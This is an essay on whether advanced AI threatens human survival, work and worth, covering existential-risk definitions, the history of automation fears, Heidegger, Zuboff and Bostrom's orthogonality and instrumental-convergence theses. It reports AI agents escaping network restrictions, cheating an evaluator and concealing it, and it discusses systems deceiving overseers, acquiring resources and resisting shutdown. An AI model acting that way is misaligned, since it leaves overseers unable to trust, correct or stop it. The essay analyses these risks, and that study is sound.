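# Does advanced AI threaten human existence, work and worth?

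## What counts as an existential threat

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI could cause human extinction, or permanently and drastically reduce what humanity can become. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, raised the concern in the mid-twentieth century. Recent improvements in AI have revived it, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than a hundred experts, with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. An older concern is that machines might do people's work so cheaply that people lose their wages, and then the standing that came with being needed.

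People who argue about "the AI threat" often have different fears in mind, or fear the same thing but disagree about when it might happen.

### Existential risk and smaller harms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). People can recover from or cope with an endurable harm, such as a car theft (personal) or a recession in one country (local). A terminal harm, such as a fatal car crash (personal) or a genocide (local), kills its victims or cripples them for good. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

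Bostrom excluded a world war with conventional weapons, and even a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, from existential threats because humanity could eventually recover from either. He still called both extremely horrible, so the classification doesn't measure how much the victims suffer.

To explain why extinction is set apart from lesser catastrophes, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit saw a much bigger one between the two wars, because only total extinction removes all the history that could still have followed. Bostrom calculated that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years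 and a billion people can live on it at a time, extinction would prevent about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. The calculation assumes that value adds up across lives, and that a life counts the same whether or not the person already exists. Many philosophers reject the second assumption. They can still regard the death of everyone now alive as the worst event in history, but they have less reason to let it outweigh every other concern.

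Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, whatever its species. A machine built on Earth arguably fits that definition, so it is unclear whether humanity in this sense would have ended if machines killed everyone and carried on. Bostrom's 2013 paper contains most of an answer: a successor might lack the qualities that people have reason to value, and intelligence alone does not supply them. In public debate about AI, people mostly avoid this question and talk about human extinction.

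Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, grouped existential catastrophes by the kind of world humanity gets locked into: one without humans, one where civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery, or one where civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. His short definition is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Passages in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* show that he, too, did not mean that only humans count.

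The philosopher Hilary Greaves has examined whether a definition can rely this heavily on "potential". Her paper *Concepts of existential catastrophe* compares definitions based on extinction alone, lost value, lost expected value and lost potential. The choice matters for AI. If machines governed a comfortable, well-fed population for ever, that would not be an existential catastrophe under a definition based on extinction alone. Under one based on potential, the answer would depend on whether human potential includes people running their own affairs. Those who fear disempowerment, the permanent loss of human control over the future, think it does.

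Four imagined cases show where the boundaries fall.

- **Extinction.** Someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The example is Bostrom's, from 2002.
- **Permanent disempowerment.** A badly programmed system takes over and pursues its faulty goals. People live on, with food and housing, but neither they nor their descendants can ever change course.
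- **Recoverable catastrophe.** Terrorists use AI to help them design a virus, and it kills a hundred million people. The survivors still have farms, laboratories and governments, and they rebuild.
- **Narrow harm.** A fraudster uses AI-written messages to empty a pensioner's savings account. This may ruin the pensioner, but the harm has a limited reach.

The number of deaths does not settle which case is which. Permanent disempowerment might kill nobody.

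### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Researchers have no agreed test for it, so they can disagree about whether a given system qualifies. Bengio and colleagues instead use the less demanding term "general-purpose AI" for systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, including today's chatbots.

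A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human in almost every field. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. Distinguishing AGI from superintelligence is useful because different fears depend on different levels of capability. A machine that merely equals an office worker, at a hundredth of the cost, could greatly lower wages, but Bostrom's calculator scenario requires a machine with an enormous intellectual advantage over everyone who might try to stop it.

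Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or humanity intend. It is difficult because developers train modern systems on examples and feedback instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and cannot fully predict what the systems will learn. Sometimes the feedback rewards the wrong thing. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making them more accurate. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from sound feedback. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

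The definition also leaves open whether a system must be aligned with "its makers" or with "humanity". A system that faithfully serves a dictator is aligned with its owner but with few other people.

### Three claims that the debate mixes

AI could be an existential threat in three senses. The first claim is that AI could kill or overpower people. The second is that machines could use people as material, like ore or timber. The third is that people could lose their economic value, and then their rights, their influence and the concern of others. Each claim can be true while the others are false.

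AI systems could be poor at nursing, plumbing and running a restaurant but extremely good at breaking into computers. Employers would still need people, so wages would hold up. Yet one of these systems could seize power grids and weapons networks to prevent its own shutdown, even if it had no use for people as raw material. Bengio and colleagues list long-range planning, deception, persuasion, recognising tests, evading oversight and self-copying as abilities relevant to loss of control. A system could have all of them and still be unable to do most jobs.

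Even if researchers solved alignment completely and every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, owners could still ask it to replace their staff. Some economists argue that if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks, wages and employment could fall a great deal. This could happen without anyone dying. Whether people would also lose standing needs a separate argument. Children and pensioners earn little and still have rights, although they have them in societies that depend on other people's work. Lost pay would become an existential risk only if it led to a loss of standing, and that in turn became a permanent loss of control.

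The claim about material is harder to separate, because people make it in two senses. In the literal sense, as with Bostrom's calculator, a machine kills people to use the matter in their bodies. This is one way the claim about killing could come true, and it doesn't require the machine to be hostile. In the looser sense, people stay alive, but someone treats them as a resource, measuring, sorting and using them for data, attention or labour without regard to their own purposes. That could happen even with full employment and humans firmly in charge of the machines.

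Mixing the claims leads people to cite the wrong evidence. Figures on freelance writers' pay are evidence about economic value, not about the risk of a takeover. A laboratory test in which a model disables its monitoring is relevant to overpowering but not to wages. A remedy for one threat can also worsen another. Better alignment would make a takeover less likely, but it might speed up the loss of jobs because employers would trust the machines with more work.

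### How the International AI Safety Report sorts the risks

Bengio and colleagues sort risks by how the harm comes about. Malicious use means employing AI for fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, or biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks arise from wide use across society and include effects on labour markets and human autonomy.

This scheme was not designed to rank severity, so a phone scam and an engineered pathogen both fall under malicious use. It only partly matches the three claims. Killing and overpowering people are spread across malicious use and loss of control. Economic value has its own chapter, but the chapter on autonomy mostly covers questions about individuals, such as whether relying on AI weakens critical thinking, and has little on political standing. No heading covers the use of people as material.

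Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Their chapter focuses on active loss of control, where systems undermine the people overseeing them. It mostly sets aside passive loss of control, where people gradually lose control by relying heavily on AI for decisions. This limits how much reassurance the report can offer, because most slow routes to disempowerment are passive.

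Experts disagree sharply about the active kind. Some find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others find them implausible, either because they think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or because they think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to three conditions that would all have to hold. The systems must be capable of undermining control, they must have a propensity to do so, and people must deploy them where they have access and opportunity. A sceptic therefore needs to be right about only one condition. But the conditions affect one another. Greater capability makes a system more useful, and competition then pushes companies to give it wider access and spend less on safeguards. On evidence up to the end of 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control,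 and that nobody could yet tell whether the warning signs from laboratories would lead to it.

An incident in 2026 tested those categories. Between May and July, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) were undergoing cybersecurity training and evaluation at OpenAI. They got past network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that no human directed the individual steps. The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts, and Bengio co-chairs this panel too. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), he said that a misaligned goal, the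 capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together outside the laboratory.

The UN panel considers control lost once people can no longer count on being able to steer, restrain or halt an AI system that acts on its own. By that definition, OpenAI arguably lost control for a while. By the Safety Report's stricter definition it did not, because people stopped the agents. An existential catastrophe would require even more, a loss of control that nobody could ever reverse.

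Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel treats the break-in primarily as a failure of model alignment when it was a failure of corporate oversight, and that it sidelines ordinary corporate liability. The panel concedes part of this, since the immediate lesson it draws is that basic cybersecurity practice had lapsed. But the two diagnoses are compatible, because weak containment explains how the agents got out but not why they cheated and then tried to conceal it.

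### Possible in principle, likely this century, possible soon

"AI could end humanity" can mean that this is possible in principle, that it is likely this century, or that the next few generations of systems could do it. A coherent scenario is enough to support the first claim, however clumsy present software is. The second needs much more support, because it assumes that someone builds sufficiently powerful systems, that alignment fails, and that nobody manages to contain the result. Informed people's estimates of that chance vary widely. The third depends on measurements of existing systems and of how fast they are improving.

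People on both sides skip these steps. Some sceptics note that today's agents make basic errors and conclude that the danger is science fiction, while some alarmed writers show that no law of nature forbids a hostile superintelligence and conclude that time is short. Either conclusion may be correct, but neither follows from the argument given.

Bostrom ties risk to what people know at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time because the people involved could not be sure. He compares such cases to an empty cave that, as far as a visitor can tell, might hold a hungry lion. Avoiding the cave is sensible because the visitor loses little by staying out. When a technology has large benefits, deciding whether to avoid it requires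 an estimate of how likely the danger is, and people dispute that estimate for AI. The UN panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it also declines to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

Statements about the next few generations go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues reported that at the end of 2025, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. According to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, the UN panel's preliminary report of mid-2026 cited a measure by which the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling every four to seven months, and said that more than a billion people used AI each week. In December 2026 the strongest systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have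 solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and they can break into well-defended computer networks. They remain imperfectly aligned, and the UN panel found no reliable method for keeping highly autonomous systems under control.

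## Early fears of replacement by machines, 1821 to 1983

People feared machines for two reasons long before anyone built an electronic computer. Some thought machines would take their work and leave them without a living. Others thought machines would eventually surpass people and replace them as the dominant beings on Earth. Economists developed the first idea and a novelist developed the second, and the two remained largely separate for most of a century.

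### Ricardo's machine

In 1811 textile workers in Nottingham, England, wrecked new knitting machines that they believed threatened their livelihood. Economists mostly told such workers that they were mistaken, and David Ricardo at first thought so too. Suppose a machine lets the same workers make four times as many stockings, but people want only twice as many. Half of the workers lose their jobs, though the money that paid them still exists, and Ricardo assumed that its owner would use it to hire people to make something else.

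Ricardo withdrew that argument in 1821, in a chapter on machinery in the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He wrote that the workers' opinion was "not founded on prejudice and error".

Ricardo imagined a capitalist with £20,000 who farms and manufactures necessities. He has £7,000 in buildings and tools and spends the other £13,000 on a year's wages. The workers produce food and necessities worth £15,000, which leaves a profit of £2,000. The next year he has half of them build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce necessities worth £7,500. After taking his usual £2,000, he still has £20,000 of capital, but more of it is now machinery and only £5,500 is left to pay workers.

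| | Before the machine | While workers build it | With the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The profit is no larger in money, but it may buy more because machinery makes goods cheaper. The fund that pays workers shrinks by more than half. The capitalist has no reason to mind, since he lives on the profit and not on total output.

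The example assumes that employers pay wages out of goods already stored, and that the machine arrives all at once. Ricardo conceded that real inventions come gradually. He also expected owners to save and invest part of what they gained from cheaper goods, so that demand for labour would soon recover. He opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home, whereas a machine at home still needed people to build and run it. That was true of a steam engine, but it would no longer hold under full automation, when machines can do every economically useful task.

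### Keynes's leisure and Wiener's slaves

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) named the problem "technological unemployment", meaning that people were finding ways to save labour faster than they could find new uses for it. He considered this "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that within a century living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high, and he suggested sharing out the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week.

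He was more worried about what people would do with their time. He thought the struggle to subsist had shaped human instincts, so a society that no longer had to struggle would lose its traditional purpose. The idle rich already lived without that struggle, and most of them seemed to him to have failed to live well without it.

The fifteen-hour week that Keynes forecast is still far off. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, noted that the average week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, but that the normal working week was still about 42 hours in 1977. Keynes's forecast also concerned averages, which don't show how the gains are distributed. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor’s Paradise Lost*, the well-off took most of the productivity gains made since the 1980s.

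The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was much gloomier than Keynes. In *Cybernetics* (1948), he argued that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, because no labourer could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The next would devalue the brain, at least for routine decisions. Skilled scientists and administrators might survive, as skilled carpenters had, but the average person would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy".

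In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), in a passage that Rough Type quotes, Wiener called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor". He made the comparison because a slave's owner pays for upkeep but not wages, and free workers who compete with slaves have to accept similar terms. He predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like a joke.

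No such depression came, but some fifteen years after *Cybernetics*, Wiener still insisted that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural". His remedy was a society based on values other than buying and selling. He took the idea to American trade union officials, who listened sympathetically but, he thought, had no training for so large a question.

### Leontief's horses

Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics, compared workers with horses. By 1982 he was arguing that human labour might not remain the main factor of production (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2016). He set out the comparison most fully in a 1983 chapter for the US National Academy of Engineering (reprinted in Fabius Maximus, 2015).

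Leontief accepted that machines had been good for workers so far. They replaced muscle, which made the minds that guided them more valuable, and real wages rose for two hundred years. But computers were replacing minds too. He wrote that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions, and that this worker was no more certain to find another job than a horse was after tractors arrived. Lower wages could delay the change, just as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the switch to tractors, but not for long, because tractors kept improving and horses need a minimum amount of food.

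He also warned against taking comfort from rising productivity, or output per worker. As a telephone exchange replaces its operators with automatic switchboards, calls per remaining operator keep rising and become infinite when the last operator leaves.

The usual figures for American horses, about 21 million in 1900 and 3 million in 1960, are about right if they include mules. Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, gives 21.5 million horses and mules in 1900 and 3.1 million in 1960, a fall of 86%. Farm census tables from the US Department of Agriculture, which leave out animals kept in towns, list the same 21.5 million for 1900 and just under 3 million for 1959. Roberts, in *The Horse*, reproduces a 1900 census count of 21.2 million that includes town animals but omits mules.

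The number of American horses and mules kept rising after 1900 and peaked at 26.5 million in 1915. Tractors took decades to replace them. American farms had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and 4.69 million in 1954, when tractors outnumbered horses and mules, according to Southeast AgNet (2026).

### Why mechanisation did not end work

Leontief's forecast has so far failed for human workers. US unemployment passed 10% in 1982 and has generally been far lower since, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Median real wages have not fallen either, although the essay says they have not risen much above their 1979 level. Far more people have jobs now than in Ricardo's day, but population growth accounts for much of that. The rise in real wages since then is better evidence that employers continued to want workers.

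Ricardo had most of the explanation when he was younger. A machine makes a product cheaper to produce, and competition lowers the product's price. Customers may then buy so much more of it that the trade needs as many workers as before. If they don't, they have money left over to spend on other things, which other people make. Economists use the term "lump of labour" fallacy for the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to be done.

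New machines also create new tasks, and nineteenth-century horses benefited from this too. When the railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But trains brought passengers and freight only as far as the stations, and horses had to carry them the last few miles. According to the LessWrong essay, the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

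This history is less reassuring than it seems. Someone studying horses in 1900 could have pointed to centuries of new technology and steady or rising demand for horses, and dismissed every warning as the lump of labour fallacy. Cheaper goods and new tasks increase the demand for work, but they do not determine who or what does it.

### What the horse comparison assumes

Canals and railways replaced horses in particular jobs, but engines in lorries, cars and tractors could do nearly all of their work, including most of the new jobs. Comparing workers to horses therefore assumes, first, that computers will become a general substitute for people, soon able to do any new task as well. Leontief thought creative imagination was an exception, but that exception looks weaker now that AI systems have solved long-open mathematical problems.

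A machine can be better than a worker without replacing them, however. Economists point to comparative advantage, the principle that a less able party can still gain from trade by doing what it is least bad at. In the LessWrong essay's example, a horse can plough one acre a day, while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles of freight. If the horse ploughs an acre, the tractor has time to haul ten more ton-miles. The horse is still useful, but the farmer will keep it only if the extra haulage earns more than the horse costs to keep. The comparison with horses therefore also assumes that the value of human work will fall below the cost of keeping a person alive. Economists now use models of wages to try to work out when that would happen.

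The comparison with horses rests on a further assumption, because the horse figures count animals and not jobs. Owners bred fewer horses when they needed fewer. Slaughter accounted for less of the decline than one might expect. In 1940, American farms lost some 314,000 horses and mules, of which federally inspected plants slaughtered about 19,000. Nobody controls the number of people in this way, so a collapse in the demand for labour would show up first in people's incomes.

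Unlike horses, people can also respond to being replaced by learning new tasks, which is how displaced workers have found other jobs in the past. This protects them only while they learn faster than machines do, or while there is work for which customers want a human being. In *Labor in the Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee argue that Leontief overlooked such differences, including how deeply social people are. People still want horses for some purposes too. Kilby cites an estimate of 9.2 million in the United States in 2003, most of them kept for recreation and company.

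Property and votes can give people an income even if nobody wants to hire them. People who own shares in the machines gain when the machines do more, but people whose only asset is their ability to work do not. Voters can tax the owners and pay everyone else, and Leontief relied on this. He wrote that if horses could have joined a political party, Congress might have put 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture at public expense. He proposed shorter hours, earlier retirement and income from outside the labour market, and pointed out that social security already did some of this. He used the comparison with horses to warn about what markets would do by themselves. It leaves open whether people whose work nobody needs would keep enough political power to insist on such payments.

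### Machines as successors

Samuel Butler also compared people with horses, 120 years before Leontief, but he expected people to do rather well. Butler was a young English writer living in New Zealand when he published *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to The Press of Christchurch, under the name Cellarius. It appeared four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*.

Butler argued that machines evolve as animals do, except that people take the place of natural selection by keeping and improving the useful ones. People also keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and Butler thought this power would one day be to machines what intellect is to people. In his account, human self-interest drives the process without any machine having to want anything, and people end up as the inferior race, related to machines as horses and dogs are to people.

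He thought the machines would treat people kindly, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and above all build them. He saw that this dependence would end if machines could reproduce without help, but he considered that very remote. The later history of American horses shows the weakness of such an arrangement, since farmers looked after large numbers of them only for as long as the horses were needed.

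The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine. Butler adds that if this is impossible, people are already enslaved. It is hard to know how seriously he meant this, since the same letter jokes about steam engines courting. In 1865 he took nearly the opposite view, that machines are extensions of the human body, and he returned to the theme in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Even if he was partly joking, his point about dependence is an early version of the passive loss of control that worries some researchers now.

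Computers made Butler's idea of machine dominance less fanciful. Wiener wrote in *Cybernetics* that automatic machinery had turned it into a "non-metaphorical problem". On the same page he compared such machinery to slave labour, bringing together the fear of being ruled by machines and the fear of losing work to them.

Both fears appeared together again in Alan Turing's talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme. Turing expected resistance from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He also argued that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. Turing did not explain why greater intelligence would lead to control, or why the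 machines would seek it.

I. J. Good, who had been the chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, explained how machines might get so far ahead. He did so in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), the paper to which History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces that concept. His argument has five steps:

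1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
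5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The third step follows almost directly from the first two. One might object that it takes thousands of specialists to design a modern computer, and outclassing each of them is not quite the same as outclassing all of them together with their laboratories and factories.

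The fourth step needs an assumption that is missing from Good's short argument. Suppose that each generation of machines is 10% more capable than the last. Capability then grows without limit. But suppose instead that improvements get harder to find, so that the first new generation adds 50% of the original level, the next adds 25%, the next 12.5%, and so on. The machines then keep improving forever but never reach twice their original level. Which pattern is closer to the truth depends on how quickly the problems get harder compared with how quickly the designers get better, and on how long each step has to wait for chips, electricity and experiments. Good's definitions are not enough to settle this, though measurements of how much AI now speeds up AI research can help. This process, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one, is now better known as recursive self-improvement.

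Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. SuperintelligenceRecord, a website that tracks predictions of this kind, lists the forecast as wrong. His mistake about timing does not count against the five steps, which concern what would happen after such a machine existed.

The condition in the fifth step, that the machine is docile, matters most for human survival. Good's argument gives no reason to expect the machine to be either docile or hostile. If it were not docile, people would have to control something that could outthink them, without its help.

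## The claim that humans could become raw material, 1936 to today

Good did not discuss what an uncontrollable machine would do with people. A common answer is that it would use them as raw material. That phrase is older than Good's paper. Martin Heidegger used it in the 1930s and 1940s when writing about how people in an industrial society come to see the world and each other, not about thinking machines. Writers on AI later introduced the literal version, in which a machine takes the matter in people's bodies or the things that keep them alive.

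### Heidegger on people as a resource

Heidegger, a German philosopher who had joined the Nazi Party in 1933, wrote the notes called "Overcoming Metaphysics" between 1936 and 1946, according to a University of Regensburg list of his works. In one of them, published in English in *The End of Philosophy*, he called man the "most important raw material".

He considered people raw material because they consume everything else. In his account, they identify their own will with the process of producing things and using them up, and the process then uses them as well. He saw the world wars as part of this process. War had become another form of consumption, which continued in peacetime until nobody could tell war and peace apart.

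At one point, Heidegger also meant almost literally that humans could become raw material. *Heidegger and the Question Concerning Biotechnology* (Van Camp, 2012) quotes his prediction, based on the work of the chemist Richard Kuhn, that factories would one day breed "human material". The phrase "human material" also appears in Heidegger's *The Word of Nietzsche*, beside a description of the earth as a source of raw materials for unlimited exploitation.

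Heidegger developed the idea in *The Question Concerning Technology*, a lecture he gave in 1953 and published in 1954. Its central term is "standing-reserve" (*Bestand*), meaning anything that counts only as a supply on call for some further use. An old windmill turns when the wind blows and stores nothing, while mined coal sits in a stockpile until someone wants heat to make the steam that keeps a factory running. A power station on the Rhine turns the river into a supplier of water pressure. Heidegger granted that the Rhine might still be a river in a landscape, but only as something for the holiday industry to send tour groups to look at.

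Heidegger saw signs that people, too, were being treated as standing-reserve in the expression "human resources" and in talk of a clinic's supply of patients. He also gave the example of a forester who walks the same path as his grandfather did but now works, whether he knows it or not, to the demands of a timber industry that needs cellulose for paper. Yet Heidegger stopped short of the conclusion his wartime notes had suggested. He argued that people can come to the very edge of being standing-reserve but never become only that, because they take part in ordering everything else about.

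*Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (Thomson, 2025) translates *Bestand* as "resources". On Thomson's reading, modern thinkers first divided the world into people, who give things value, and objects, which have none of their own. Later, people came to be seen as objects too, leaving only resources to optimise. Heidegger thought this outlook came before the machines it helped to produce, so Thomson does not blame any particular device for it, whether nuclear weapons or AI.

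It is hard to say what would count against such a view. When an interviewer from the magazine *Der Spiegel* asked Heidegger what was wrong with technology, he answered that the uncanny thing was that "everything is functioning" (quoted in Van Camp). The danger he had in mind is therefore fully present even when the technology works and nobody gets hurt, so accident statistics could neither confirm nor refute it. That makes the view nearly useless as a forecast, though it can still be a fair criticism of how people value things. For example, a hospital manager who thinks about patients only as bed occupancy has missed something even if every patient recovers.

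Van Camp also questions Heidegger's fear that breeding people to a plan would destroy the human essence. Heidegger insisted that this essence had nothing to do with biology, so it is unclear why changing people's biology would threaten it.

### Zuboff on experience as a resource

The American scholar Shoshana Zuboff applied the idea to the economy in her 2019 book on what she calls surveillance capitalism. She defines it as an economic order that "claims human experience as free raw material" for hidden practices of extraction, prediction and sales, a definition reprinted in *The Definite Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (Zuboff, 2020). According to *'The goal is to automate us'* (2019), a press article about the book, companies offer free services that billions of people happily use, then watch what those people do in great detail, often without their explicit consent.

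The raw material here is a record of behaviour. The person is more like the land that a mining company digs up, though the comparison is imperfect because recording someone's searches doesn't stop them from making the same searches tomorrow. The harm comes later, when a company uses these records to predict and steer people. Zuboff considers this as serious a threat to human nature as industrial capitalism was to the natural world.

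She blames a form of capitalism that has found a use for digital technology, whereas Heidegger describes an entire outlook on the world, which legislators cannot regulate as they can companies. But neither writer argues that anyone will kill people for the material in their bodies, and that claim needs different premises.

### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom (2012) supplied those premises in *The Superintelligent Will*. He first warned against assuming that machines will want what people want. Even an alien would presumably have evolved, and might care about food, injury or its offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these.

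The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding the means to an end. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as the axes of a graph, at right angles to each other, where nearly every point is a possible mind. A machine could be brilliant and want only to count the grains of sand on a beach, calculate the digits of pi or make paperclips. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple system has no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

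Many people object that a truly intelligent being would see that counting sand is pointless, or that killing is wrong. One reply draws on the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could know every moral truth and be unmoved by it. Bostrom also gives replies that do not depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate action by themselves, a machine might have other desires that outweigh them. It might become extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs, or its design might be so alien that it had nothing resembling beliefs and desires.

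He also borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a future Tuesday. One may well call this man irrational, but he could be excellent at arranging to have all his operations on Tuesdays, and intelligence here means only that kind of skill.

This defence works largely because the thesis covers only which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. Bostrom went further in one place, judging that a machine that cares only about pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. That judgement looks less secure now that developers train the leading systems on huge amounts of human writing. They don't know how to make such a system care only about pi, or how to make it reliably care about people.

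The reason to fear a machine that counts sand comes from instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will seek the same means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008, using the term "basic drives". Bostrom thought the word "drives" misleading. People have no drive to fill in a tax return, but people with all sorts of aims do it because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of most of those aims.

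He lists five such means. An agent that survives can keep working on its goal, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own life. It also has a reason to keep its goals as they are, since a later version of itself with other goals would work on something else. Clearer thinking, better technology, and more matter and energy help with most projects.

Each of these has exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that partners could trust it to keep a bargain. Acquiring knowledge takes time and effort, and some agents are better off without it. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain.

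### Why a machine might want so much

The claim about raw material depends mainly on the last item on the list, matter and energy. Bostrom argues that a machine would have reason to gather large amounts of both even without the concern for status that often leads people to pile up wealth. Advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything a goal might require, such as more computers, spare copies or stronger defences. Gathering them would also keep getting easier. A single probe that builds copies of itself could start a spread through much of the reachable universe, so even a slight benefit would justify launching it. A machine whose goal concerned only one planet could still use distant resources to protect that planet or to work out better plans for it.

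His most extreme case is a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it cannot be perfectly certain that it counted correctly, so it checks, builds more equipment and checks again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the machine never has a reason to stop if using extra resources has no drawback for it and it has no better use for them.

That example depends on a machine that pursues even the tiniest remaining chance of error. A machine designed to stop at 99.9% certainty would make its paperclips and leave everyone alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, has replied that companies would not be satisfied with such a machine. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company would regard it as a failure and build another. Systems that persist with hard problems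 sell better than systems that give up. His reply has some merit, but it needs an argument that persistence at an assigned task would lead a system to seek unlimited matter and energy.

Bostrom, too, qualified the reasoning, which applies best to a superintelligence that can expand easily and has no serious rival. A superintelligence without the technology to expand easily may use up more resources than it gains. If it has rivals of similar strength, strategy complicates the reasoning in ways that he admitted nobody fully understood.

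His conclusion combines the two theses. A superintelligence whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would often have a reason to gather as many resources as possible and to remove threats. People might be threats, he added in a footnote, but "they certainly constitute physical resources". The machine might cooperate with people for years because that produced more digits, but it would turn on them as soon as it expected to produce more without them. This describes what a machine would do if it could overpower humanity, and whether it could is a separate argument.

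### Atoms, sunlight and habitat

The best-known version of this claim comes from Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2008 that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, quotes it in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Yudkowsky's sentence describes indifference very well, but it is misleading about atoms.

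Eight billion people with an average weight of 50 kilograms, children included, weigh about 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> kilograms. The Earth weighs about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> kilograms, so human bodies make up about one part in 15 trillion of the planet. They consist mostly of oxygen, carbon and hydrogen, which are easy to find elsewhere. They are also poor fuel. At roughly 10 megajoules per kilogram, burning every human body would release about as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in 25 seconds.

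Sunlight is more interesting. The Sun shines in all directions, and the Earth blocks a disc of radius *r* = 6.4 × 10<sup>6</sup> metres at a distance of *d* = 1.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> metres. Its share of the total is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere of radius *d*:

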